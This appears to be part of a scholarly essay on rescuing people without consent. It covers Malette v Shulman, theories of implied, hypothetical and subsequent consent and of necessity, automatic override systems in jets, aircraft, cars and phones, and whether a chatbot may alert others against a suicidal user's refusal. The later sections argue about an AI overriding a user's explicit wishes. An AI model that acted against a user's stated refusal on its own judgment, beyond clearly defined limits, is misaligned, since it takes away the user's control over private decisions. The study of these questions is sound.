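Shulman argued that the card was open to doubt because Malette might have left her faith, signed under pressure from her family, misunderstood the risks, or changed her mind once she faced death. The court replied that these were speculations, and that carrying the card was a sign of her continuing resolve. If there had been real evidence against the card, he could have treated her like any other patient. His inability to explain the risks to her did not entitle him to ignore the card, since she had written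 it for occasions when nobody could explain them.

English law would probably have treated the card differently. Sections 24 to 26 of the Mental Capacity Act make valid advance refusals binding, but an adult refusing life-sustaining treatment must do so in writing, state that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk, and sign it before a witness who also signs. Malette's card had no witness, so it would not have been binding, though a doctor would still have had to consider it when deciding what was in her best interests.

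The Act also allows a doctor to treat a patient when he is unsure whether she has made a valid and applicable refusal, because he is not liable for treating her unless he is satisfied that one exists. If he withholds treatment, he is protected as long as he reasonably believes that there is one. A refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that circumstances have arisen which the patient did not foresee and which would have changed her decision.

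Suppose the adult in case C, who recorded a refusal of rescue in advance, has a heart attack and her watch detects it. If she refused only blood, or only resuscitation, she has not refused an ambulance, so the watch can call one and pass on her refusal, and the paramedics can decide whether it applies. If she refused to have anyone called, the reasoning in *Malette* supports not calling, because the company can no longer assume that she would want help.

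But a refusal of all rescue is much broader than Malette's. The court gave weight to her having refused a single procedure that ordinary people understand. Someone who ticks a box marked "never contact anyone" may be thinking of an embarrassing false alarm rather than a severe allergic reaction that an injection would cure. A company that wants to honour such refusals should ask users what dangers they have in mind and whether the instruction applies even if they might die. The Act's rules on advance refusals would not settle the matter, because they cover only treatment by someone providing health care.

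*Malette* does not cover a refusal that a person recorded to stop others from preventing her suicide. The court stressed that the case had no element of suicide and that the state's interest in preventing it was not at stake.

### Four justifications for acting without consent

Courts can apply the doctrine without agreeing on why it is right. The reason matters more when someone wants to extend the doctrine to a new kind of rescuer, because different reasons support different limits.

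#### Implied consent

Doctors often defend emergency treatment by claiming that the patient has in effect agreed to it. People can consent by their conduct. A woman who attends an annual check-up, for example, does not have to say that the doctor may touch her. According to the argument, people who go out in a country with ambulances accept emergency care in the same way, because they know that anyone who collapses in the street will be treated.

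The premise that going out expresses acceptance is weak, because most people cannot avoid going out and few think about ambulances when they do. Silence is not consent either, unless the person had the chance to speak. Simons borrows an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, in which the chair of a board proposes a date for the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members who could have objected have agreed, but one who was unconscious at the time has not.

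The consent-only rule already accepts prior authorization, which includes a case a defender might cite, the owner who switches on her watch's fall detection. A defender might also reply that the law can treat people as if they had consented. Simons discusses a rule of this kind, but it covers only trivial intrusions with large social benefits, such as brushing past a passenger on a crowded bus. A blood transfusion is not trivial, and neither is a message telling a man that his wife is in danger. If companies could rely on implied consent, they might treat opening an account as agreement to any alert they chose to send.

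#### Hypothetical consent

On the second account, a rescuer may act because the person would have agreed if someone could have asked her. We require consent because people's own wishes should govern their lives. When nobody can ask her what she wants, the rescuer respects her wishes best by doing what she would have asked for. Nearly everyone would ask to be saved, so he may save her unless something suggests that she is different.

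The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave an influential version of this argument in 1972. He proposed that rational people would agree in advance to some limited interference, as insurance against their own future mistakes and weaknesses. Another version appeals to what the particular person would accept, rather than what rational people in general would. The two can conflict when the person holds unusual values.

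The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical consent "is no consent at all". He was criticizing its use in political theory, but the objection applies here too. Suppose a man would have sold his car to his neighbour for $5,000 if asked. The neighbour still may not take the car and leave the money on the doorstep.

Simons answers by drawing on David Enoch's 2017 article on hypothetical consent, which suggests asking why actual consent matters in a given case and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. The car's owner can decide whether to sell, and the neighbour took that decision away from him. An unconscious woman cannot decide anything for now, so the rescuer takes no decision away from her. He can still affect whether what happens to her fits her values, and her hypothetical consent can guide him in that.

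This reply works only when asking is impossible. Simons therefore treats what he calls presumed consent as a fallback, since otherwise a doctor who could reliably guess what patients would agree to could treat them without ever asking. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, set similar limits. The evidence that the person would agree must be overwhelming, there must be no chance to ask, and the act must prevent a serious loss, not merely provide a benefit. Feinberg's example is pushing a man out of the path of a truck when there is no time even to shout. An AI company that could predict its users' answers very accurately would still have to ask those who can reply.

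#### Subsequent consent

Rosemary Carter argued in 1977 that a person's later consent can justify paternalistic interference. Each adult has authority over her own life and can use it to give up a complaint against someone else. If she later learns all the facts and approves of what the rescuer did, she no longer has a complaint, so the rescuer's act does not wrong her.

This consent comes too late to guide a rescuer. During the transfusions, Shulman could not know whether Malette would thank him or sue him, and a patient who dies cannot consent afterward. A supporter can reply that a rescuer should act on a reasonable prediction of what the person will think. But the prediction can be wrong, so the supporter has to decide whether a careful rescuer acted rightly even if the person never approves. If so, the prediction justified the act, not the later consent, and the theory comes close to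 hypothetical consent.

A second difficulty is that the intervention may produce the approval. Some patients later approve of treatment they resisted, but their approval shows little if the treatment changed their values. Supporters can exclude such approval, but they then need a way to recognise it.

#### Necessity and best interests

The remaining account justifies acting by the person's interests rather than her consent. Requiring consent makes sense only if somebody can give or refuse it. When nobody can, the person still has interests, and whoever is present must choose between helping her and leaving her, which may kill her. So a rescuer may do what her interests require, and no more. The UBC Wiki describes the legal defence of necessity in similar terms, as permission to protect the life, health or property of someone who cannot help themselves in an emergency.

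The Ontario court preferred necessity to implied consent as the explanation of the emergency doctrine. Necessity also covers people to whom hypothetical consent is difficult to apply. *Re F* concerned the sterilization of a woman with a severe mental disability who could not make the decision herself. It is hard to say what she would have chosen if competent, because she might then have been a very different person.

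The danger is that rescuers will act on their own idea of what is good for a person instead of hers. Judged only by his patient's medical interests, Shulman did the right thing. But in *Re F*, Lord Goff said that necessity does not justify acting against a person's known wishes, as long as she could form them rationally. The Mental Capacity Act also requires anyone judging a person's best interests to consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the views of people close to her. But the Act does not make her wishes decisive unless she has made a binding advance refusal, and the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to best-interests tests partly for this reason.

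The emergency doctrine seems to need both necessity and hypothetical consent. Necessity explains why a stranger may do anything at all to someone who has not agreed. Hypothetical consent better explains why a card refusing treatment, found in a patient's purse, should stop the stranger from saving her life.

### Where the theories diverge

Most of the theories support helping an unconscious stranger. Suppose a hiker finds a man unconscious on a mountain path and knows nothing about him. Necessity permits the hiker to call for help, and so does hypothetical consent, because most people would want it. Only implied consent fails to support the rescue, since the man has done nothing to express agreement. One walker in a hundred might have preferred to be left alone, and the hiker would then unknowingly act against his wishes. But a rescued man can still refuse further treatment when he wakes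 up, whereas nobody can correct the mistake if he wanted help and died without it.

These standards can lead to different decisions when a person has unusual values. Suppose Malette had carried no card, but her daughter had arrived before the transfusions and explained her beliefs. If the doctor asks what Malette herself would have chosen, he withholds the blood. If he asks what rational people in general would accept, he probably gives it. A doctor judging her best interests under the English Act would have to consider her beliefs but could decide either way. The Ontario court treated the daughter's objection only as confirmation of the card, and declined to rule on what a relative could refuse on her own authority.

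Enoch would also consider why a person refused. As Simons reports his argument, it is morally worse to give blood to an unconscious Christian Scientist who would refuse it on religious grounds than to an unconscious patient who would refuse it only from fear of needles. The first refusal comes from a deep commitment, while the second patient might be glad to lose his fear. Simons finds this somewhat persuasive, but he thinks a doctor with clear proof of either refusal should obey it. His view is safer for AI, because a company that could disregard refusals it considered shallow would have a reason to judge many of them that way.

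For the third person, the intervention itself would cause the later approval. Suppose a man becomes delirious and an AI alerts relatives he has avoided for years because they belong to a strict religious group. They take him in, and after a year with them he is grateful for the alert. The alert is justified under a standard of subsequent consent, but not under one of hypothetical consent if he would previously have chosen any other help. A best-interests standard could support either answer, depending on whether his new contentment counts.

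A person's later approval can carry some weight even when the intervention caused it. A man delirious with fever may pull out his drip, recover when doctors give him antibiotics, and thank them. The antibiotics led him to approve by restoring his own judgment, whereas relatives who gradually give someone new values win approval by changing what that person cares about. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the person valued before or what sound judgment is, and later approval establishes neither. It is therefore better used as evidence of what a person wanted than as a justification in itself. Even that evidence would be weak if a chatbot raised the alarm about a user and then kept talking to the user every day and defending its decision.

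| Justification | A stranger | A person known to hold unusual values | A person whose approval the intervention would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied consent | Does not support acting | Does not support acting | Does not support acting |
| Hypothetical consent | Act | Follow the person's own values; the "rational people" version may differ | Follow the values held beforehand |
| Subsequent consent | Act if approval is likely | Do not act if disapproval is likely | Act, unless the theory excludes approval of this kind |
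| Necessity or best interests | Act | Consider the values, but they may not decide the matter | Unclear |

### What carries over to an AI

The doctrine is not limited to doctors, because the Restatement's rule covers anyone who acts to prevent harm to another person, including the man who tackles a pedestrian to protect them. Designers could hold an AI system to the same conditions. It would have to presume that the user can decide, ask before acting, look for a recorded refusal, and do no more than the danger requires. If a driver is unconscious and about to crash, a passenger does not need her permission to reach for the brake. It is hard to see why the car should need her permission to stop if its systems can establish the same facts.

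An AI that only exchanges text is in a much worse position than a doctor because it cannot examine anyone. Shulman could measure Malette's blood pressure and see that she was bleeding. A chatbot whose user stops replying cannot tell whether he has collapsed or gone to bed. If he does reply, there is usually time to ask for his consent. The incapacity exception would therefore apply to text chatbots mainly when a user is plainly confused or delirious. A drunk user who makes sense would still be presumed able to decide.

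A doctor's examination beforehand matters less if the AI only calls someone who can examine the patient. Paramedics can check her, read her advance refusal and leave if she is well. If it was a false alarm, she loses some privacy and may be very embarrassed, but nobody has treated her against her will. When a machine takes physical control, no such check follows, so its makers need better evidence of incapacity beforehand.

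Doctors are also licensed, and a court can judge their conduct by their profession's standards. The judge in *Malette* could find that Shulman was competent and careful because other doctors knew how to manage a patient in shock. No comparable professional standard exists for deciding when a chatbot should alert a relative. A regulator could write one, but until then a company would largely set the standard for its own conduct.

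A patient can also take a doctor to court. Malette knew who had given her blood and on what grounds, and she won damages although the transfusions had done her no bodily harm. A user whose secret reached her family would need the company's records to find out why the system raised the alarm, and she would need somebody to hold responsible. In *Schloendorff*, the hospital escaped liability because the court saw its surgeons as independent professionals, but the patient could still have sued the surgeons. An AI model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so if its developer could avoid liability for its decisions in the same way, the user would have no remedy. New York's highest court abandoned the hospitals' immunity in 1957, in *Bing v. Thunig*. A company that wants its system to have a doctor's authority to act in emergencies should likewise accept liability for what the system does.

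## Machines that act when their user stops responding

Some machines already override people who do not respond, and they are the closest thing in everyday use to the incapacity exception. An F-16 can pull up before it hits the ground, a light aircraft can land itself, a car can stop in its lane, and a phone can call an ambulance. Each lets a conscious user take over or cancel, and treats a lack of response as a sign that the user cannot.

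### Fighter jets that pull up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, protects pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may have fainted in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up, or been looking at something else.

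The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, written for the US Air Force, explains that the system prompts the pilot to act when a crash is likely. If he does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to him. He can also override it. The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's flying and to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the software waits until the last moment to intervene.

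Shapiro describes a student pilot who fainted during a turn. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet, and the software pulled it out of the dive less than four seconds before it would have crashed. His instructor, watching from another cockpit, could not tell at first whether the software or the student had pulled the jet up.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it is older. Classifying an incident as a save is also partly a matter of judgement. The EurAsian Times reports that, for the F-22, the Air Force Safety Center attributes three saves to the software and Lockheed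 Martin only one.

The record is impressive even on the lowest count, and in earlier tests of the system the Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure. Other forces want it too. After an F-16 pilot disappeared off Taiwan in January 2026, lawmakers there urged the air force to install it faster, according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

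### Aircraft that land themselves

In 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots did not answer air traffic controllers for nearly four hours before the plane crashed, killing all six people on board. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that this accident inspired Garmin, an electronics company, to build Emergency Autoland.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the American aviation regulator, lists three ways to start Autoland. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The software can also react to erratic flying by steadying the aircraft and checking whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, a related function first takes the aircraft down to thicker air, and then the software makes the same check. If nobody responds, Autoland picks a runway, broadcasts the words "pilot incapacitation" by radio, lands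 and brakes to a stop. AOPA's *Hands off*, an article from an American pilots' association, explains that a pilot can cancel at any stage by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one known real activation. On December 20, 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely, announcing on the way that the pilot was incapacitated.

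Neither pilot was incapacitated. Both had put on oxygen masks immediately, and Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that, according to the operator, they deliberately left the system in control. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current wrote about the flight, but a pilot flying nearby had recorded one of them on the radio, and the recording supports the operator's account. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can fly an aircraft to safety outside a test, but it provides no evidence that the system can tell an incapacitated pilot from one who is content to let it fly.

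That distinction matters because the regulators certified Autoland for use when the pilot is incapacitated. Garmin argued that an aircraft without a working pilot will probably crash anyway, and the regulators accepted lower standards of reliability than they require of automatic landing on airliners. Autoland cannot detect other traffic, does not check whether a runway is closed, and will not change course when a controller asks. Those risks are reasonable for someone who would otherwise die, but harder to defend when two qualified pilots are at the controls. The King Air's flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by incapacitation.

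### Cars that stop

Several carmakers sell systems that stop a car when its driver no longer responds. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist reacts when the driver stops steering and using the pedals. It sounds warnings and jolts the car with the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, it keeps the car in its lane, turns on the hazard lights and stops. General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers the car on mapped highways, uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. If the driver isn't, it flashes lights, then gives a spoken warning, and finally stops the car and contacts the company's emergency staff. In either car, a driver who becomes responsive again can take over by steering or braking.

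There is much less public evidence on these systems than on the F-16. Stories of individual rescues do not show how often a car stops for a driver who was only distracted, and a car stopped on a motorway endangers everyone behind it.

### Phones that call for help

Apple launched Crash Detection in 2022 on its iPhone 14 and newer watches. When the sensors register what looks like a severe car crash, the device shows an alert. If the owner does not respond within 20 seconds, it calls emergency services and plays a recorded message with its location. The Fox Business report *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* describes the wait as a ten-second delay followed by a ten-second countdown with loud whoops. An older feature, Fall Detection, also calls emergency services when a watch wearer falls hard and then lies still for about a minute.

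Falling skiers soon set off Crash Detection in large numbers. In Summit County, Colorado, automatic crash calls rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Some of the skiers had not fallen. In Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023), an official said a device could register a chairlift ride as driving and the skier's stop at the bottom of the slope as a crash. Roller coasters had triggered the feature earlier, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*.

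Dispatchers had to follow up every call. If the owner did not pick up, Summit County sent the ski patrol to the coordinates. In Cook County, Minnesota, one dispatcher works at a time and also looks after the jail's inmates. The sheriff there told Fox 29 that 155 false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of staff time, or about twelve minutes each (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*). Emergency centers answer calls in the order they arrive, so a skier's false alarm can delay help for someone with a heart attack. These figures measure the burden on dispatchers but not the overall benefit, because they do not include drivers whom an automatic call saved.

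### What a countdown can establish

A countdown tests for incapacity by requiring one small action that nearly every conscious person could perform and would want to perform if nothing were wrong. Silence is weaker evidence of incapacity when more unharmed people fail to answer.

Suppose phones register 1,000 jolts that resemble crashes, and ten of the owners are unconscious. If the other 990 all cancel the call, the phones make ten calls, all genuine. If one in ten of the unharmed owners misses the alert, the phones also make 99 false calls, and only about one call in eleven is genuine. The sensors are equally good in both cases, which differ only in how many people notice the alert.

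Skiers often do not notice the crash alarm, with the phone deep in a padded jacket and the wind in their ears. The Livermore Fire District's *Apple's Crash Detection* reports that responders have tracked down unharmed people who did not know their device had called. If a dispatcher calls back, the skier will probably miss the call for the same reason he missed the alarm. Using an alarm to test whether someone can respond works much better in a cockpit, where the warning appears on displays directly in front of the pilot.

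The King Air pilots stayed silent for another reason. They knew what the aircraft was doing, could have stopped it, and let it continue. Autoland's radio message was wrong about why they had not intervened, but Autoland did not override them, because they had accepted its help. They resemble the board members in Simmons's example who hear the chair propose a date and raise no objection. When a user stays silent through a countdown, a machine may therefore have one of two grounds for acting, either that the user cannot object or that the user does not want to. Both grounds fail if the user never noticed the warning.

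Designers can reduce that risk by making the alert harder to miss, waiting longer, or requiring a second sign such as lack of movement. But waiting longer also delays help. A phone can wait 20 seconds after a crash because an ambulance takes minutes to arrive, but an F-16 in a steep dive would hit the ground in that time.

### Does buying the product count as permission?

These systems differ in how close they come to having the user's explicit permission in advance.

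| System | Whom it covers by default | How a conscious person stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Pilots of equipped jets | Acts on the prompt or overrides the system |
| Autoland | Everyone aboard an equipped aircraft | Disconnects the autopilot |
| Driver monitoring | Varies by model; Super Cruise works only after the driver turns it on | Steers or brakes |
| Crash Detection | All owners of supported devices, unless they turn it off | Dismisses the alert |
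| Fall Detection | Watch owners aged 55 and over; younger adults must turn it on | Dismisses the alert |

The buyer of a new aircraft comes closest to giving prior consent. Piper made Autoland standard on the 2020 version of its M600, which cost about $3 million, and advertised it as a reason to buy. Someone who spends that much and then flies the aircraft himself has almost certainly learned what the Autoland button does, so he has in effect given permission, even if he never signed anything.

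The Air Force, not the pilot, decides what software an F-16 carries. The pilot knows about Auto GCAS and can override it, but he would have trouble refusing to fly with it. The Air Force also has its own reasons for installing it. The Air Force doctor who argued for the system calculated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft. Because the intervention protects public property as well as the pilot, even a supporter of the consent-only rule could accept it without his agreement.

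Buying a phone is much weaker evidence of consent, because the buyer may never learn that the phone can call an ambulance automatically. An owner can turn the function off in the Emergency SOS settings, as The Colorado Sun explained, but only if she knows it exists. On a strict reading, the consent-only rule allows Fall Detection for a 30-year-old who turns it on but forbids Apple from activating it for a 70-year-old who has never opened the settings, even though the older owner is more likely to need it.

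Apple could largely solve this problem by asking every new owner to choose during setup. The rule would then have little downside, since most people would presumably say yes. If supporters of the rule instead counted a well-publicised default with an easy off switch as permission, they would be relying on implied consent again, which companies could abuse in the same way.

Passengers usually have not consented to an automatic landing. Ryan (2026), in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, reports that one new model has activation buttons throughout the cabin, so a passenger who sees the pilot slump can start the landing herself. If Autoland starts on its own, she has had no say. Garmin designed the passenger screens to keep her hands away from the button that disconnects the autopilot, because it feared that a frightened passenger would do something dangerous. Yet it is hard to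 identify a decision that the system takes from her, since she was never flying the aircraft and did not command the pilot whom the software replaces. Her safety is also reason enough to land the aircraft, whatever the pilot would have wanted.

The consent-only rule is therefore fairly easy to defend for vehicles carrying several people. It is harder to defend when someone is travelling alone and never gave permission, like the driver in case B, who borrowed the car that morning and collapses on an empty road. Hardly anyone would want the car to keep going. A supporter of the rule can either keep it and accept occasional deaths or make an exception for people who cannot respond.

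### Why a responsive user is different

All four systems react to danger that instruments can measure. Readings of altitude, speed and deceleration do not depend on what the user means, and engineers can test the software on them thousands of times before anyone relies on it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, which makes its behaviour easier to predict than a chatbot's. In case A, where a conscious adult tells a chatbot of a plan to end their life and has authorized nothing, the only evidence of danger is what the person writes.

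The designers of these systems can also assume they know the user's goal. A pilot diving at a mountain wants to miss it, even if he is awake and has misread his instruments. He is like the man on Mill's damaged bridge, who lacks a fact and would change course if he knew it. The user in case A may already know all the relevant facts, and people disagree about whether the machine should protect him from his own decision.

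If a chatbot company tells a man's wife that he is suicidal, the action is also harder to undo, because he cannot make her forget it. Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, and a driver who wakes up can drive on.

The countdown fails most clearly when applied to a chatbot. After a jolt, it works because it separates unharmed people, who can cancel the alert, from unconscious people, who cannot. Suppose a chatbot told the user in case A that it would alert someone in 20 seconds unless he pressed a button. A user who had made a dark joke would press it, and so would one who was serious and wanted nobody to interfere. The company would know that the user was awake and had refused, but it would be no closer to knowing whether he was in danger. If it obeyed the button, it would never override a determined user, and if it ignored the button, the countdown would only delay the alert.

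## The case for acting against a refusal when self-harm is imminent

When a chatbot user describes a plan to end his life and asks the chatbot to tell nobody, the emergency doctrine does not cover him, because he can speak for himself. Anyone who would override him needs a reason to discount that request. Philosophers usually look for that reason in John Stuart Mill's example of the damaged bridge.

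### What Mill's bridge permits

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this was no real infringement of the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

This permission applies only when the danger is certain and there is no time for a warning. It also depends on the man's ignorance, so, as The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out, it justifies only a temporary restriction. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill allowed only a warning, because the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

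This reasoning does not cover a man who wants to fall. But Mill made a parenthetical exception to his rule that a bystander may only warn someone about a risky bridge. The bystander may do more if the person is a child, delirious, or in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting properly. That last group could include many people in a suicidal crisis, and the modern argument for overriding them owes more to this exception than to the bridge example.

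### Feinberg's voluntariness test

Joel Feinberg developed the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book about the limits of criminal law. Mill's main example depends on ignorance, but Feinberg asked more generally whether a choice is voluntary. A choice can be less than fully voluntary if the person is incompetent, coerced, deceived or mistaken about an important fact, or if something temporary, such as exhaustion, drink, panic or severe pain, is distorting his judgment. A man who decides to die an hour after his wife leaves him may know all the facts and still not be choosing voluntarily.

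Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg is a soft paternalist because he never counts harm to oneself as a reason to prohibit a sufficiently voluntary choice. Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is graver and harder to reverse. A man who has had three drinks can still choose voluntarily enough to buy a sofa, but perhaps not to end his life.

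An observer usually cannot tell at once whether a choice is voluntary, so Feinberg allowed interference for long enough to find out. The delay gives the observer time to ask questions and lets panic or drunkenness wear off. If the choice proves voluntary, the interference must end. Without that limit, a suspicion that someone was not choosing freely could justify confining him indefinitely.

### The argument and its premises

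Applied to imminent self-harm, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many suicidal crises are brief, and people in them are often ambivalent.
2. Death is irreversible.
3. A short delay costs little by comparison, because the person can still act afterwards.
4. Therefore, if there is real doubt about whether the choice is voluntary, others may intervene briefly to find out.

The argument appeals even to people who dislike paternalism. In *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, Cholbi remarks that paternalism is harder to oppose in practice than in theory, since many liberal-minded people also appear to support compulsory seatbelts. *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains that suicide looks like the best case for interfering because the person often gives up a longer and better life, and because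 there is reason to suspect that impulse, overwhelming suffering or depression has impaired his judgment.

The second premise is true, but it could justify indefinite delay. If a small doubt justifies a day's delay because death is irreversible, then any doubt left at the end of the day justifies another. Feinberg's theory avoids this because it allows interference only to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Someone who keeps renewing the delay because death is so bad, rather than to answer that question, has become a hard paternalist.

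The third premise, that delay does little harm, is less plausible for a chatbot's alert than for a bystander's physical restraint. A man held back at a bridge loses a few minutes. A chatbot can only alert someone else, which is harder to undo and can lead to a police visit or a hospital stay.

### How long suicidal crises last

Most evidence for the first premise comes from interviews with survivors. In *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, Simon, Swann and colleagues studied 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston whose attempts doctors classed as nearly lethal. They asked how much time had passed between deciding and acting. Twenty-four percent said less than five minutes, including seven people who said one second. Means Matter, a suicide-prevention project at Harvard, reports that another 47 percent in the same study said an hour or less.

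In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 48 percent said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt, and 74 percent said that ten minutes or less had passed between deciding to act and the attempt. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

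A brief suicidal crisis can occur in someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts. Two-thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, so the "first current thought" was often not their first thought of suicide. *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads*, which combines a survey with interviews, reports that 44 percent of survey participants who had made such an attempt called it impulsive, opportunistic or unreflective. Yet three of the seven people interviewed had lived with suicidal thoughts for many years. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that someone may work out a plan long before deciding to carry it out.

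Survivors may also differ from people who die. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* calls it well established that people who die by suicide premeditate for weeks, months or even years, and adds that impulsive attempts are less lethal. The Innsbruck results partly fit this, because patients whose crisis had lasted longer than ten minutes showed a stronger intent to die. If this pattern holds generally, the people with the shortest crises are also the least likely to die in them.

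Simon and colleagues, by contrast, found that impulsive attempters were less likely than others to have expected to die, but that their injuries were just as severe. They suspect that their 24 percent figure underestimates the share of fatal attempts that are impulsive. Their sample cannot settle whether impulsive attempts are less lethal, because it left out milder attempts. Means Matter cites evidence from police or medical examiners' reports that one-third of young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis within the previous 24 hours, though some of them may have been considering suicide before the crisis.

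Speed alone is weak evidence that a choice is not voluntary, since people accept jobs and marriage proposals in less than ten minutes. Ambivalence is better evidence. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 survivors described a sudden decision, and the interviews indicated that they had made it without resolving their ambivalence. One said the doubts had only gone quiet. Five described dissociation, such as numbness or feeling dazed. The sample is tiny, and people who survive may have been more ambivalent than people who die.

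Impulsiveness and depression are both reasons to doubt that a choice is voluntary, but they often apply to different people. In the Houston study, half of the 20 people who had attempted suicide and were not depressed had acted within five minutes of deciding, compared with a fifth of the 130 who were depressed. A short delay could be enough for an impulse to pass, but depression can last for months, so a depressed person's judgment may be no better the next day. In that case, a brief intervention mainly creates a chance to offer treatment. If the person declines it, anyone who wants to keep intervening must justify much longer coercion.

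If crises are brief, a rescuer must act quickly. If OpenAI's reviewers started when the person decided and took the full hour allowed, about seven in ten of the Houston group would already have harmed themselves. The review might start earlier, because about a third had told someone or left clues beforehand.

The brevity of a suicidal crisis can also be a reason not to override anyone. Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. She said that people in an acute crisis do not realise they are unlikely to feel as strongly in a few days, or even a few hours. But she advises that the chatbot help the user get through the next ten minutes and offer to connect him with a crisis line. She and other specialists wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies that most suicidal crises are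 brief, and urged them to avoid "carceral responses".

If ten minutes of conversation can get a user through the crisis, the chatbot achieves the delay without going against his wishes. Mill's requirement that there be no time for a warning also supports talking first. The case for an override begins when talking has failed or the user is about to leave, and by then the company may have only minutes to act.

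### What happens to people who survive

In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden followed up 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Critics sometimes object that someone determined to die will simply try again, but this is strong evidence that suicide is not inevitable once a person has decided on it.

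The result is weaker evidence that stopping the 515 people kept them alive. People who hesitate are easier to stop, so this group may have been more ambivalent than people nobody reached in time. Some probably received psychiatric care afterwards, in which case the result reflects that care as well as a brief delay. Death records can also miss people who moved away or changed their names.

*Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide* (2016), a larger study, avoids some of these problems by starting with first attempts, including fatal ones. It covers 1,490 residents of a Minnesota county whose first known attempt came to the attention of doctors or the coroner. Forty-eight died in that attempt. Of the 1,442 survivors, 33 later died by suicide during 3 to 25 years of follow-up, so almost 98 percent did not.

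More than half of the 81 suicides in the Minnesota data happened at the first attempt, which supports the argument because waiting until someone has survived an attempt would be too late for most of those who died. But 27 of the 33 later deaths came within a year, which limits the argument because it suggests that a crisis can return soon after it seems to have passed. The odds of later suicide were about a fifth as high for survivors with a scheduled psychiatric appointment as for those without one. Nobody assigned the appointments at random, so the patients who received them may have differed in other ways.

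For a minority, the danger lasts much longer. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, which followed patients for 37 years, reports that suicides continued for almost four decades after the first recorded attempt. A brief intervention can get someone through one crisis, but it cannot rule out another.

According to BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping*, researchers linked new safety nets at the Golden Gate Bridge to a 73 percent fall in suicides there. They had only a year of data after the installation and could not measure whether people attempted suicide elsewhere instead. The result is also not direct evidence for alerts, because a net protects everyone without anyone reading a private message or judging an individual's state of mind.

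### Whether people approve afterwards

Supporters also point out that many people come to accept an intervention they once refused. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 267 American psychiatric patients within two days of admission and again four to eight weeks after discharge. About half of those who first said they did not need to be in hospital later said they had needed it. Very few changed their minds the other way.

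However, the patients' views of how much others had coerced them barely changed. Those who had felt coerced did not seem grateful, even if they now thought they had needed to be hospitalized. Someone can believe he was ill and still object to how others treated him.

Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) studied involuntary patients in England and found that 40 percent of those they interviewed a year later considered their admission justified. They interviewed only about a quarter of the eligible patients at that point, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 percent, if everyone they missed disapproved, to about 85 percent, if everyone they missed approved. In a later study of 11 European countries, Priebe and colleagues (2010) found that after three months, the share of patients who thought their admission was right ranged from 46 to 86 percent across countries.

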